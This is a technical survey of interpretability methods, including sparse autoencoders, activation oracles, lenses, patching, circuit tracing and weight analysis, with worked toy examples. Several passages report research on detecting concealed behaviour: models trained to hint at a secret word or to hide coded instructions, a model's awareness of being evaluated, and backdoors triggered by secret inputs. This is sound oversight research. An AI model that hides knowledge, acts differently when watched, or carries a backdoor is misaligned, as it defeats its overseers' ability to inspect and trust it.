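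This defence applies equally well to individual neurons, since they describe the activations without any reconstruction error and every feature is some combination of them. If we still have to work out the right combinations from the later layers, we have not decomposed the model. The defence is stronger if the features are much easier to understand than neurons, but we have to test the features to show that they are.

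Another objection is that we cannot judge whether a model is safe from its weights alone. The weights of a classifier that separates A from B might be harmless on one task and dangerous on another, so we need data to learn what A and B are. This is a good reason to keep reading activations, but it is compatible with the argument, which only requires that the choice of features also reflect how the model uses them. Transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and parameter decomposition, which splits up the weights, both add such information. However, a transcoder might still divide an unused curve into features if the layer merely rotates the curve and passes it on.

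The four cases show that sparse autoencoders can fail, but not how often. The failure rate is hard to measure because nobody knows the true features of a large language model, so researchers have tested autoencoders in settings where the true features are known or where there should be little to find.

### Random networks and random directions

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The random copies have learned nothing, so they should score much lower on a good test of learned features. In another control, every occurrence of a token got a new random starting vector. The same word then no longer produced consistent activations, so no description should fit the resulting features.

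A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. The control scored near chance, as expected, but in the largest model the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The two versions' scores differed more in smaller models.

A random network can do this well because it still gives each token a consistent starting vector. Its random layers transform that vector without erasing which token it came from, so a feature that responds to a single word is easy to find and label. Heap and colleagues supported this explanation by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random ones. The trained models may therefore have had more abstract features that the label scores did not reflect.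 Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find nothing beyond what is in random networks.

Korznikov and colleagues constructed activations from known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these vectors, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time. These settings favour the autoencoders, because researchers studying a real model don't know either number.

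An autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well even when its dictionary misses most of the true features. When every true feature was equally common, three of the four designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

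Next, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. One version fixed the feature directions. Another fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature activates. A third limited how far each feature direction could turn.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
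| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results cast doubt on the usual measures, but the partly random autoencoders still learned something. In the third version, a direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target initially at right angles to it, where 1 is a perfect match. The experiment shows that good scores do not require freely learned directions, but not that the learned directions are meaningless.

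The random starting point, or seed, also affects the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 that found autoencoders highly sensitive to their seeds or settings, including Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. If two dictionaries for the same layer differ, at most one can be the set of features the model uses. The training text matters too, because the autoencoders in the synthetic test mostly found common features, and the text determines which features are common. Anyone who uses a feature to explain a prediction should check whether it reappears with another seed and another dataset.

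### Shapes that random concepts also make

Similar problems arise when researchers study how features are arranged. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that categories form simplices, which are shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra. The directions for four kinds of animal, for example, might be the corners of a tetrahedron. The paper also reported that concepts in a hierarchy are at right angles to each other in a particular way.

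Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in the post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with random groups of words and got the same shapes. Random concepts, and even pairs with opposite meanings, also showed the same right angles. They found the same geometry with random, untrained word vectors, so training cannot be the cause.

The geometry of high-dimensional space explains most of this. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a single plane, which is very unlikely in thousands of dimensions. Random directions are also nearly at right angles to each other. In 2,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.02, and the cosine of a right angle is zero. The original analysis had also applied whitening, which evens out the variation across dimensions and makes this effect stronger.

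The order of the days around a circle is harder to dismiss as chance, because seven random directions would rarely fall in the order of the week. But even a meaningful shape might reflect only the data. Goodfire tested one such shape in a network trained to predict images of a car on a hill. Moving the activations along a curve made the car in the predicted image move smoothly up and down, whereas moving them in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images. This is much better evidence that the network used the curve than the shape of the curve alone.

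### Asking a language model about activations

Even when each feature has a label, someone still has to combine the labels into an explanation. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. They trained a language model to do this using activations from conversations in which another model had been told to behave in a certain way. The questions were about those instructions, for example what tone the assistant was using.

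Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the method. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. To use one, a researcher records activations from the original model and writes a question preceded by placeholder tokens. The oracle processes the question, but after its second layer the software adds one recorded activation vector, v, to the vector h at each placeholder:

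new h = h + (length of h)·v / (length of v)

This gives each recorded vector the same length as the oracle's own vector at that position, so the oracle receives each vector's direction but not its original length. Losing the length could matter in the small network. The inputs (1.4, 0.6) and (2.3, 0.7) give hidden activations of (1, 0.8) and (2, 1.6), which point in the same direction, but the network outputs "yes" for the first input and "no" for the second. Losing the length is probably less serious in a transformer, which rescales its residual stream before using it.

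Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about one million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions a model had received, from Pan and colleagues' data
- yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review was positive
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations

The last kind provides almost unlimited training data because the right answer is already in the text. Adding more varied tasks generally made the oracles better at problems they had not been trained on.

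Karvonen and colleagues ran their main tests on models whose hidden knowledge the researchers already knew. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. An oracle that had never seen activations from these versions named the word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another task, where models followed coded instructions without revealing them, the figures were 59% and 52%. Across four kinds of test, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method that used internals, and on three they also matched or beat methods that only prompted the model. One prompting method, which had the model continue a sentence beginning "The secret is", was often competitive.

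Tests like these are valuable because a plausible answer is not enough to pass. They also show how often an oracle can be wrong. With a 21% success rate, most of its answers on that task were incorrect, though reading different tokens improved the result.

### How a fluent answer can be wrong

Like any probe, an activation oracle can recover information that the original model never uses. It also has a language model's general knowledge, so it may fill gaps with a likely guess. If the activations show only that a text is about a bridge near San Francisco, the oracle might output "the Golden Gate Bridge". A reader could not tell from the answer which part came from the activations.

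The oracle's stated confidence does not solve this. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites evidence that a language model's written confidence is almost unrelated to whether its answer is correct, and finds the same problem in some oracles. It also cites a study in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. For example, "The model is considering how to respond" would be true in almost any case.

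An oracle can also miss a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence from an oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. So if an oracle doesn't mention deception, that is weak evidence that the model isn't representing it.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to ask whether a model believed it was being evaluated or in real use. Because oracles may favour the option mentioned last, the researchers asked the question in both orders and averaged the results. They also compared the scores for the two answers, which is more informative than reading a single written reply.

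More recent oracles receive activations from much more of the model. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a recipe from Choi and colleagues that feeds activations from every layer of a model into the corresponding layers of the oracle. The oracle's training tasks include answering questions about the user, predicting surrounding text, and predicting the model's response or next reasoning step. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* describes another improvement, which is to sample several answers and keep only those that mostly agree. This should remove some random mistakes, but an oracle that has learned the wrong association will repeat it across samples.

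All these methods need someone to run the model on a suitable input first. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead trained a language model to read the weights of tiny transformers. They wanted to detect backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. The language model was trained without any backdoored networks, but it scored 0.81 on a varied set of backdoors, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

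These networks had only about 2,000 parameters. Kabra and colleagues say that the oracle detects statistical signs of a backdoor, not its mechanism. A language model could reproduce a network's computation from its weights only after they split the work into steps and used ordinary code for some of them. So a diagnosis based on weights can also be fluent but shallow.

### Words a model is disposed to say

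Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derive descriptions from the model itself, without training another model to write them. For each word in the vocabulary, they look for a direction that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, is named after the kind of matrix that Golden also used.

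One method calculates matrices that describe how a small change to the residual stream at a chosen layer would affect the final layer at the same position and every later one. It averages these matrices over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, J, for the layer. To read an activation vector, the method multiplies it by J, then applies the model's usual conversion to token scores. The highest-scoring tokens form the description. The logit lens, an older method, skips J and converts the activations directly, which works less well in early layers.

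The averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from how the model uses it in one context. But the average may not be accurate for any particular context. In the small network, the slopes for x1 in the four linear regions are −1, 2, −3 and 0. If all four regions were equally common, the average slope would be −0.5, which matches none of them. A lens readout therefore suggests what an activation usually does, but we need a further test to explain a particular prediction.

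Gurnee and colleagues ran such tests by swapping words. They measured how much of an activation lay along the directions for two words, then exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar two-step questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

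They also tested whether these directions affected the answer more than others did. On 90 two-step questions, they found a direction for the unspoken middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part that could be built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when they stopped the change from spreading back into the lens directions. As with the easy and hard features that Lampinen and colleagues studied, the amount of variation was a poor guide to importance.

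Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens directions to a global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available to many processes. But the lens gives an incomplete account of a prediction. It covers only concepts that match single tokens, its readouts are mostly unintelligible in the first third of the model, and the directions active at any moment account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

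The lens can also show a concept that the prediction does not depend on. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the readout explained only the answer to the naming task.

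The opposite happened when the model continued text with lines of a fixed width. It had to track the character count to break lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model had to state the count, and swapping them changed its answer. The same swap did not change where the model broke lines, so a list of words from the lens would have left out the character count that determined the line breaks.

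## Changing activations to test what the output depends on

On the three data points where x2 was half of x1, a high h2 went with "yes", which could wrongly suggest that h2 supports that answer. Changing h2 alone shows that it counts against "yes". If we lower h2 from 1 to 0 at (2, 1) and leave h1 unchanged, the score rises from 1.5 to 4.5.

To test what the output depends on, researchers change activations partway through the computation, let the rest run as usual and compare the outputs. In ablation, they remove an activation or replace it with a fixed value, such as zero. In patching, they replace it with the value it had when the network ran on another input. In steering, they add a chosen amount along some direction.

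### The replacement value

The result of an intervention at (2, 1) depends on what replaces h2.

| Replacement for h2 | New h2 | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4.5 | yes |
| Its average over the three data points | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| Its value at (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 3 | yes |
| Its value at (2, 0) | 2 | −1.5 | no |

Compared with zero, h2 lowered the score by 3, but it raised the score by 3 compared with its value at (2, 0) and made no difference compared with its average. All four rows follow from the same weight of −3, so they don't conflict, but someone who reported only the second row might conclude that h2 was irrelevant.

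The average of h1 over the three points is 2, which is also its value at (2, 1). Replacing both units with their averages therefore still gives a score of 1.5, so by this test the prediction depends on neither unit. But replacing an activation with its average shows only what makes an input different from the average input, and (2, 1) is the average of the three points.

Setting an activation to zero has a different drawback, which is that it can create combinations of activations no real input produces. At (3, 0), h1 is 2 and h2 is 3. Setting h1 to zero leaves h2 at 3, and no inputs between 0 and 3 produce that pair. In a deep network, later layers would then receive activations unlike any that occurred in training, and the output might change because those layers handle them badly, not because a particular piece of information is missing. Patching reduces this risk by using values from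 real inputs, but a patched network still mixes activations from two inputs. In their compact proofs, Gross and colleagues avoid choosing a replacement value by assuming the most harmful one, but this guarantees a level of performance and doesn't measure what one activation contributed.

### Tracing a circuit backwards from the answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these methods to study how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong answer is "John". They measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's score from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

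The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding any that appears twice and outputting the one that is left. To see whether the model did something similar, Wang and colleagues wrote a second version of each sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and there was no right answer. They then used a method they call path patching, in which they ran the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its value from the second version. They made the replacement only along routes that led from that head to a chosen destination without passing through another head. A large fall in the score difference meant that the head's direct effect on the destination mattered.

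They started with the final scores as the destination and worked backwards.

1. Three "name mover" heads in the later layers did most to raise the right name's score. On average they gave it 59% of their attention. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues multiplied names directly through the heads' weights. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.
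2. Four "S-inhibition" heads in slightly earlier layers steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues patched their output, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John".
3. Four heads detect the repetition. At the second "John", two of them attend to the first "John" and two attend to the word after it. The second pair depends on further heads that record, at each word, what the previous word was.

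The repetition heads pass on the position of the first "John" more than the name itself. Patching in a different position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8%. A list of inputs that activate the repetition heads would not have shown whether they pass on mainly the position or the name.

The full circuit has 26 heads. Some of them lower the correct name's score, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model avoid large penalties when it is wrong.

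### How complete the circuit is

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. They didn't replace it with zero because later layers may depend on a head's usual output. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that a name was repeated, which is part of what the model has to work out. After the ablation, the circuit kept 87% of the original score difference.

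That figure is weak evidence that the circuit is the right one. A smaller circuit, which left out two of the seven kinds of head, differed from the full model by only 0.1, while the complete circuit differed by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. If the full model does much better, something outside the circuit must be doing what the removed heads did. The two stayed close when the removed heads were chosen at random or belonged to one class. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the whole score difference, and most of those sets had no obvious meaning.

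Wang and colleagues had earlier found a reason for concern. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They identified eight of these "backup" heads, some of which had copied the right name little or not at all before the ablation.

We can build the same effect into the small network by adding a unit b = ReLU(2 − h1) with an outgoing weight of 2. At (2, 1), b is zero and the score is still 1.5. Setting h1 to zero removes 4 from the score, but b rises to 2 and adds the 4 back. The ablation leaves the score unchanged, so h1 appears not to matter, although it contributed 4 to the score in the original run.

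Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but they did not test this. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues that found similar compensation in large language models. A small effect from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component was unimportant. Path patching had correctly identified the name movers because it changed only their direct effect on the scores and did not let the other heads respond.

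Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict correctly when the model would make mistakes. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence about Mary between the two clauses, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

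Their account also leaves out the feed-forward layers. The model could still do the task when Wang and colleagues removed any one of these layers except the first, but it failed when they removed all the layers after the first together. The circuit also explains only why the model ranks one name above the other, not its whole output. On average, the model gave the right name a probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and kind of sentence, well below 99.3%. Part of the gap may come from stricter scoring, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank "the" above both.

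### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues averaged over many sentences to explain how a model performs a task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, introduced a method for explaining a single next-token prediction. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output and their effects on each other.

They first train a transcoder to replace the model's feed-forward layers. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input using a small number of active features, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. In their version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the graph because one feature can replace a chain of similar features that repeat the same information from layer to layer.

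Next, they fix the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values for the prompt, as Golden did. They also add an "error node" wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real layer's output, to make up the difference.

With everything else fixed, the effect of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

contribution of A to B = (strength of A) × (weight from A to B)

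The contributions to B add up to the value that determines whether B is active. The small network's score at (2, 1) is likewise the sum of 4, −3 and 0.5.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points out that only one part of this product depends on the input. For the most direct route between two features, the weight depends only on the transcoder, so it is the same for every prompt. Attribution graphs therefore combine both ways of explaining a prediction, since the strengths come from running the network and the weights come from its parameters.

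But the weights alone can be misleading. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights connect unrelated features that never activate together, so these connections have no effect in practice. Golimblevskaia and colleagues address this by keeping only unusually large weights and checking that the tokens they point to activate the feature. For features that respond to particular words, the resulting descriptions were at least as good as those from methods that use a large dataset and another language model.

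A complete graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the parts that most influence the output, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. They then group similar features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have associated Dallas directly with Austin.

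The graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that promote naming a capital city. This group and the Texas features together activated features that promote the word "Austin".

The graph describes the transcoder's version of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

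The Sacramento result is the strongest evidence because the two-step account predicts that specific new answer. If the model had only associated Dallas with Austin, there would be no reason for the California features to lead to Sacramento. Gurnee and colleagues later tested their Jacobian lens with a similar swap, of "spider" for "ant".

The experiments support the order of the steps in the graph and the direction of their effects, but not the exact size of each contribution. Researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and pushed them to negative values, which is a stronger change than removing them. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues note that the intervention method makes some effects on features within the altered layers certain to match the graph, so they give most weight to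 changes in the model's output.

An arithmetic example shows the limits of these predictions. For 36 + 59, the graph had one route that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98. It seems to have kept the rough size and added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

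### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

Error nodes are one reason. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, normalized for the size of the activations. Without error nodes, the best transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original for only half of a varied set of prompts. Adding error nodes makes the output match exactly because they insert whatever was missing, but nobody can interpret these nodes or trace them further back. In one case, the model refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the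 graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

Matching the output also does not guarantee that the graph will predict the effects of changes. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the transcoder version. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers.

Freezing attention also means that the graph can't explain why the model attends to a particular token. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". The model probably attended to that token because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question without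 showing how the model had identified 1945 as correct. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as interactions between features.

Finally, the graphs normally show only active features, although a prediction can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. Explaining why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that the "can't answer" features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", on which they were active. Without a suitable comparison, it is hard to know which of the millions of inactive features matter.

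### A patch that opens a new route

Patching can also make an activation seem important when the network does not normally use it. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that copies its input, x, to its output through three hidden units:

a = x, b = 0, c = x

output = 0·a + 2·b + c

The information travels through c. The output doesn't depend on a, and b could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose the input is 1, so the activations (a, b, c) are (1, 0, 1), and we patch in values from a run with input 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). Patching c alone changes the output from 1 to 5, which matches the run with input 5.

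Now suppose we patch only along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines a and b equally. The two runs differ by 4 in a and 0 in b. Projecting this difference onto the direction gives a step of 2 in both units, so the activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This patch works as well as the first one, even though it doesn't change c. The output doesn't depend on a, but the difference in a determined how far the patch moved b, which never changes in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

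In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activations cannot affect its output. Makelov and colleagues searched one of these layers for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had switched places. They measured success by the percentage by which the patch reduced the difference between the names' scores. On average, the names score equally at 100%, and the wrong name scores higher above that.

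| What they patched | Reduction in score difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found within that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

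If the model uses a direction, removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output should change the patching effect little. This held in the residual stream, but in the feed-forward layer the removal eliminated most of the effect. The first row is an even simpler warning, because patching one direction had a large effect while patching the whole layer, including that direction, did not.

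Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information. They also argue that a correct direction can fail the test, as c does in the three-unit network. When they removed the part of c that cannot affect the output, patching along the rest gave 1.8 instead of 5.

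This counterexample depends on the remainder of c being shorter than the original direction, which shrinks the patch. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but this calculation shows that it disappears. It also disappears for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0), because with only one output, both directions leave the same remainder. The test therefore cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, although it did separate the two cases in GPT-2.

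Wu and colleagues' stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence is that the feed-forward patch changed the answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A score difference can halve without changing the answer, for instance if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so three with an effect of this size could together change the answer. Both points are reasonable, but researchers still need to compare a patched direction with the whole component.

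The dispute also led to a refinement of the original circuit. Wu and colleagues searched for the signal that encodes which name came first. Changing one direction in the residual stream after the second layer of S-inhibition heads changed the answer as predicted about 70% of the time. Changing any single head in that layer was less effective, and changing the two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified there worked less than 20% of the time. Those two mattered most, but the rest of the layer contributed too, so a circuit diagram that lists only the most important heads makes the computation look more concentrated than it is.

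### Several explanations can pass the same test

In the three-unit network, both c and the direction (1, 1, 0) pass the patching test for carrying x. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between them is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates would swap their roles. The distinction is easier to defend in a real model, where the competing directions lie in different components.

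Something similar can happen with whole circuits. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits that each produce the answer. If we test an explanation by checking whether its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, three different explanations pass, because either circuit alone is enough and so are both together.

Researchers can also start from a proposed algorithm instead of a circuit. They hypothesize which activations hold each of the algorithm's intermediate values, replace those activations with the ones from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that checking every combination of inputs is often impractical, so researchers estimate this accuracy from a random sample.

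The paper used networks small enough to allow a test of every possible explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the interchange test. A perfect result for one explanation therefore does not rule out the others. These were tiny networks computing logical functions, and it remains unclear how many of the other explanations would remain if the tests covered a wider set of inputs or favoured simpler explanations.

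The problem gets much worse if the translation between activations and the algorithm's values can be arbitrarily complicated. Most studies require it to be linear, so that each value corresponds to one or a few directions. Sutter and colleagues removed this restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) and proved that, under fairly general assumptions, any network can then be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, they got perfect interchange accuracy on the sentences about Mary and John from language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

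The small network suggests why, because its input can be calculated from its activations when both units are on: x1 is (h1 + h2 + 1)/2 and x2 is (h1 − h2 + 1)/2. A flexible enough translation could therefore compute x1 times x2, and someone might then claim that the network multiplies its inputs when only the translation does. Hewitt and Liang found the same weakness in powerful probes, which could learn a task by themselves. The remedy is also similar, which is to restrict the translation and check that it fails on a network that has not learned the task.

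### A chip whose workings are known

Researchers can rarely check the results of these methods against a complete and correct explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017) could, because in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* they applied neuroscience methods to a computer chip that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor in early home computers and games consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record and disable every transistor.

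In the recordings, the activity of some transistors clearly varied with the brightness of the pixel being drawn, much as a visual neuron might respond to light. But those transistors do not represent brightness in any useful sense. Other analyses found real signals, such as the clock that keeps the chip's operations in step, but did not show what those operations were.

Jonas and Kording then disabled one transistor at a time, which is a form of ablation. Some transistors were essential for one game but not for the other two. No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong or any other game, however. Each one performs a tiny general operation, such as part of an addition, and the games differ in which operations they use. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but it measured behaviour far too coarsely to show what those transistors did. Neither method recovered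 the chip's organisation into registers, an arithmetic unit and the circuits that decode instructions.

Unlike a processor, a trained network does not run a separate program. Jonas and Kording also did not use their knowledge of the chip to design better interventions. Wang and colleagues went further with GPT-2 by changing the name and its position separately, which showed what information a head passed on as well as whether the task needed it. A similar experiment on the chip would change the two numbers entering an adder and check the sum, but only someone who already suspected that the transistors were adding would think to try it.

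## Taking the weights apart

An intervention can test an explanation of a network only after someone has proposed one. The weights are another place to look for explanations. They contain the whole learned function, including its behaviour on untested inputs, but they are unlabelled and can be split into parts in many ways.

The first layer of the small network has this problem. Apart from a constant, it turns x1 and x2 into x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. We can split its weights by unit, so that one piece sends the sum to the first unit and the other sends the difference to the second. We can also split them by input, so that one piece adds x1 to both units and the other adds x2 to the first unit and subtracts it from the second. In both splits, the pieces add up to the same four weights, so we can't tell from the weights alone which split to prefer.

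### Reading weights without a dataset

Singular value decomposition, which Golden used on the matrices for single prompts, also works on the weights themselves. It ranks a matrix's pairs of directions by how much the matrix stretches each input direction. The small network's first layer stretches every direction by the same factor (the square root of 2), so the ranking cannot distinguish the two splits. Exact ties are rare in real networks, but the ranking still leaves out the ReLU that follows, and in the small network that ReLU is what makes the sum and the difference important. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes the results of early studies that used singular vectors as limited in interpretability.

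The weights of a transcoder are easier to label because its features are sparse. For each feature, WeightLens, a method by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, collects the tokens whose starting vectors best match the direction the feature reads. It adds the tokens that describe any earlier feature with an unusually strong connection to this one. It then runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature, so it needs no dataset beyond the one used to train the transcoder.

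WeightLens produced a description that passed this check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the other features probably depend on context, which a single token cannot supply. Descriptions based on activations were also poor for these features, so the difficulty isn't specific to weights. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that many strong connections in the weights also appear in attribution graphs for relevant prompts, but some do not hold in every context. The weights therefore show which connections are possible, but finding those used in a particular prediction still requires an attribution graph for its prompt.

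Another option is to build the network so that its formula comes apart exactly. Each unit in a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs and has no ReLU. Pearce and colleagues studied such layers in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Suppose a unit outputs x1 times x2. For every input,

x1·x2 = (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4

The output is a quarter of the square of the inputs' sum minus a quarter of the square of their difference. At (2, 1), this gives 2.25 − 0.25 = 2. Each output of a bilinear layer with any number of units can be written as a weighted sum of squares along perpendicular directions, and standard algebra finds these directions from the weights alone. One formula covers all inputs because the layer has no linear regions.

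The feed-forward layers of Llama 3 come close to this design, but they apply a smooth curve to one of the two quantities they multiply, so the algebra no longer holds. Even in a purely bilinear network, the formula is this simple for only one layer. A second layer produces fourth powers and a third produces eighth powers, with many more terms each time. The directions also need labels, and labeling them usually requires looking at data.

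### Letting the network's behaviour choose the split

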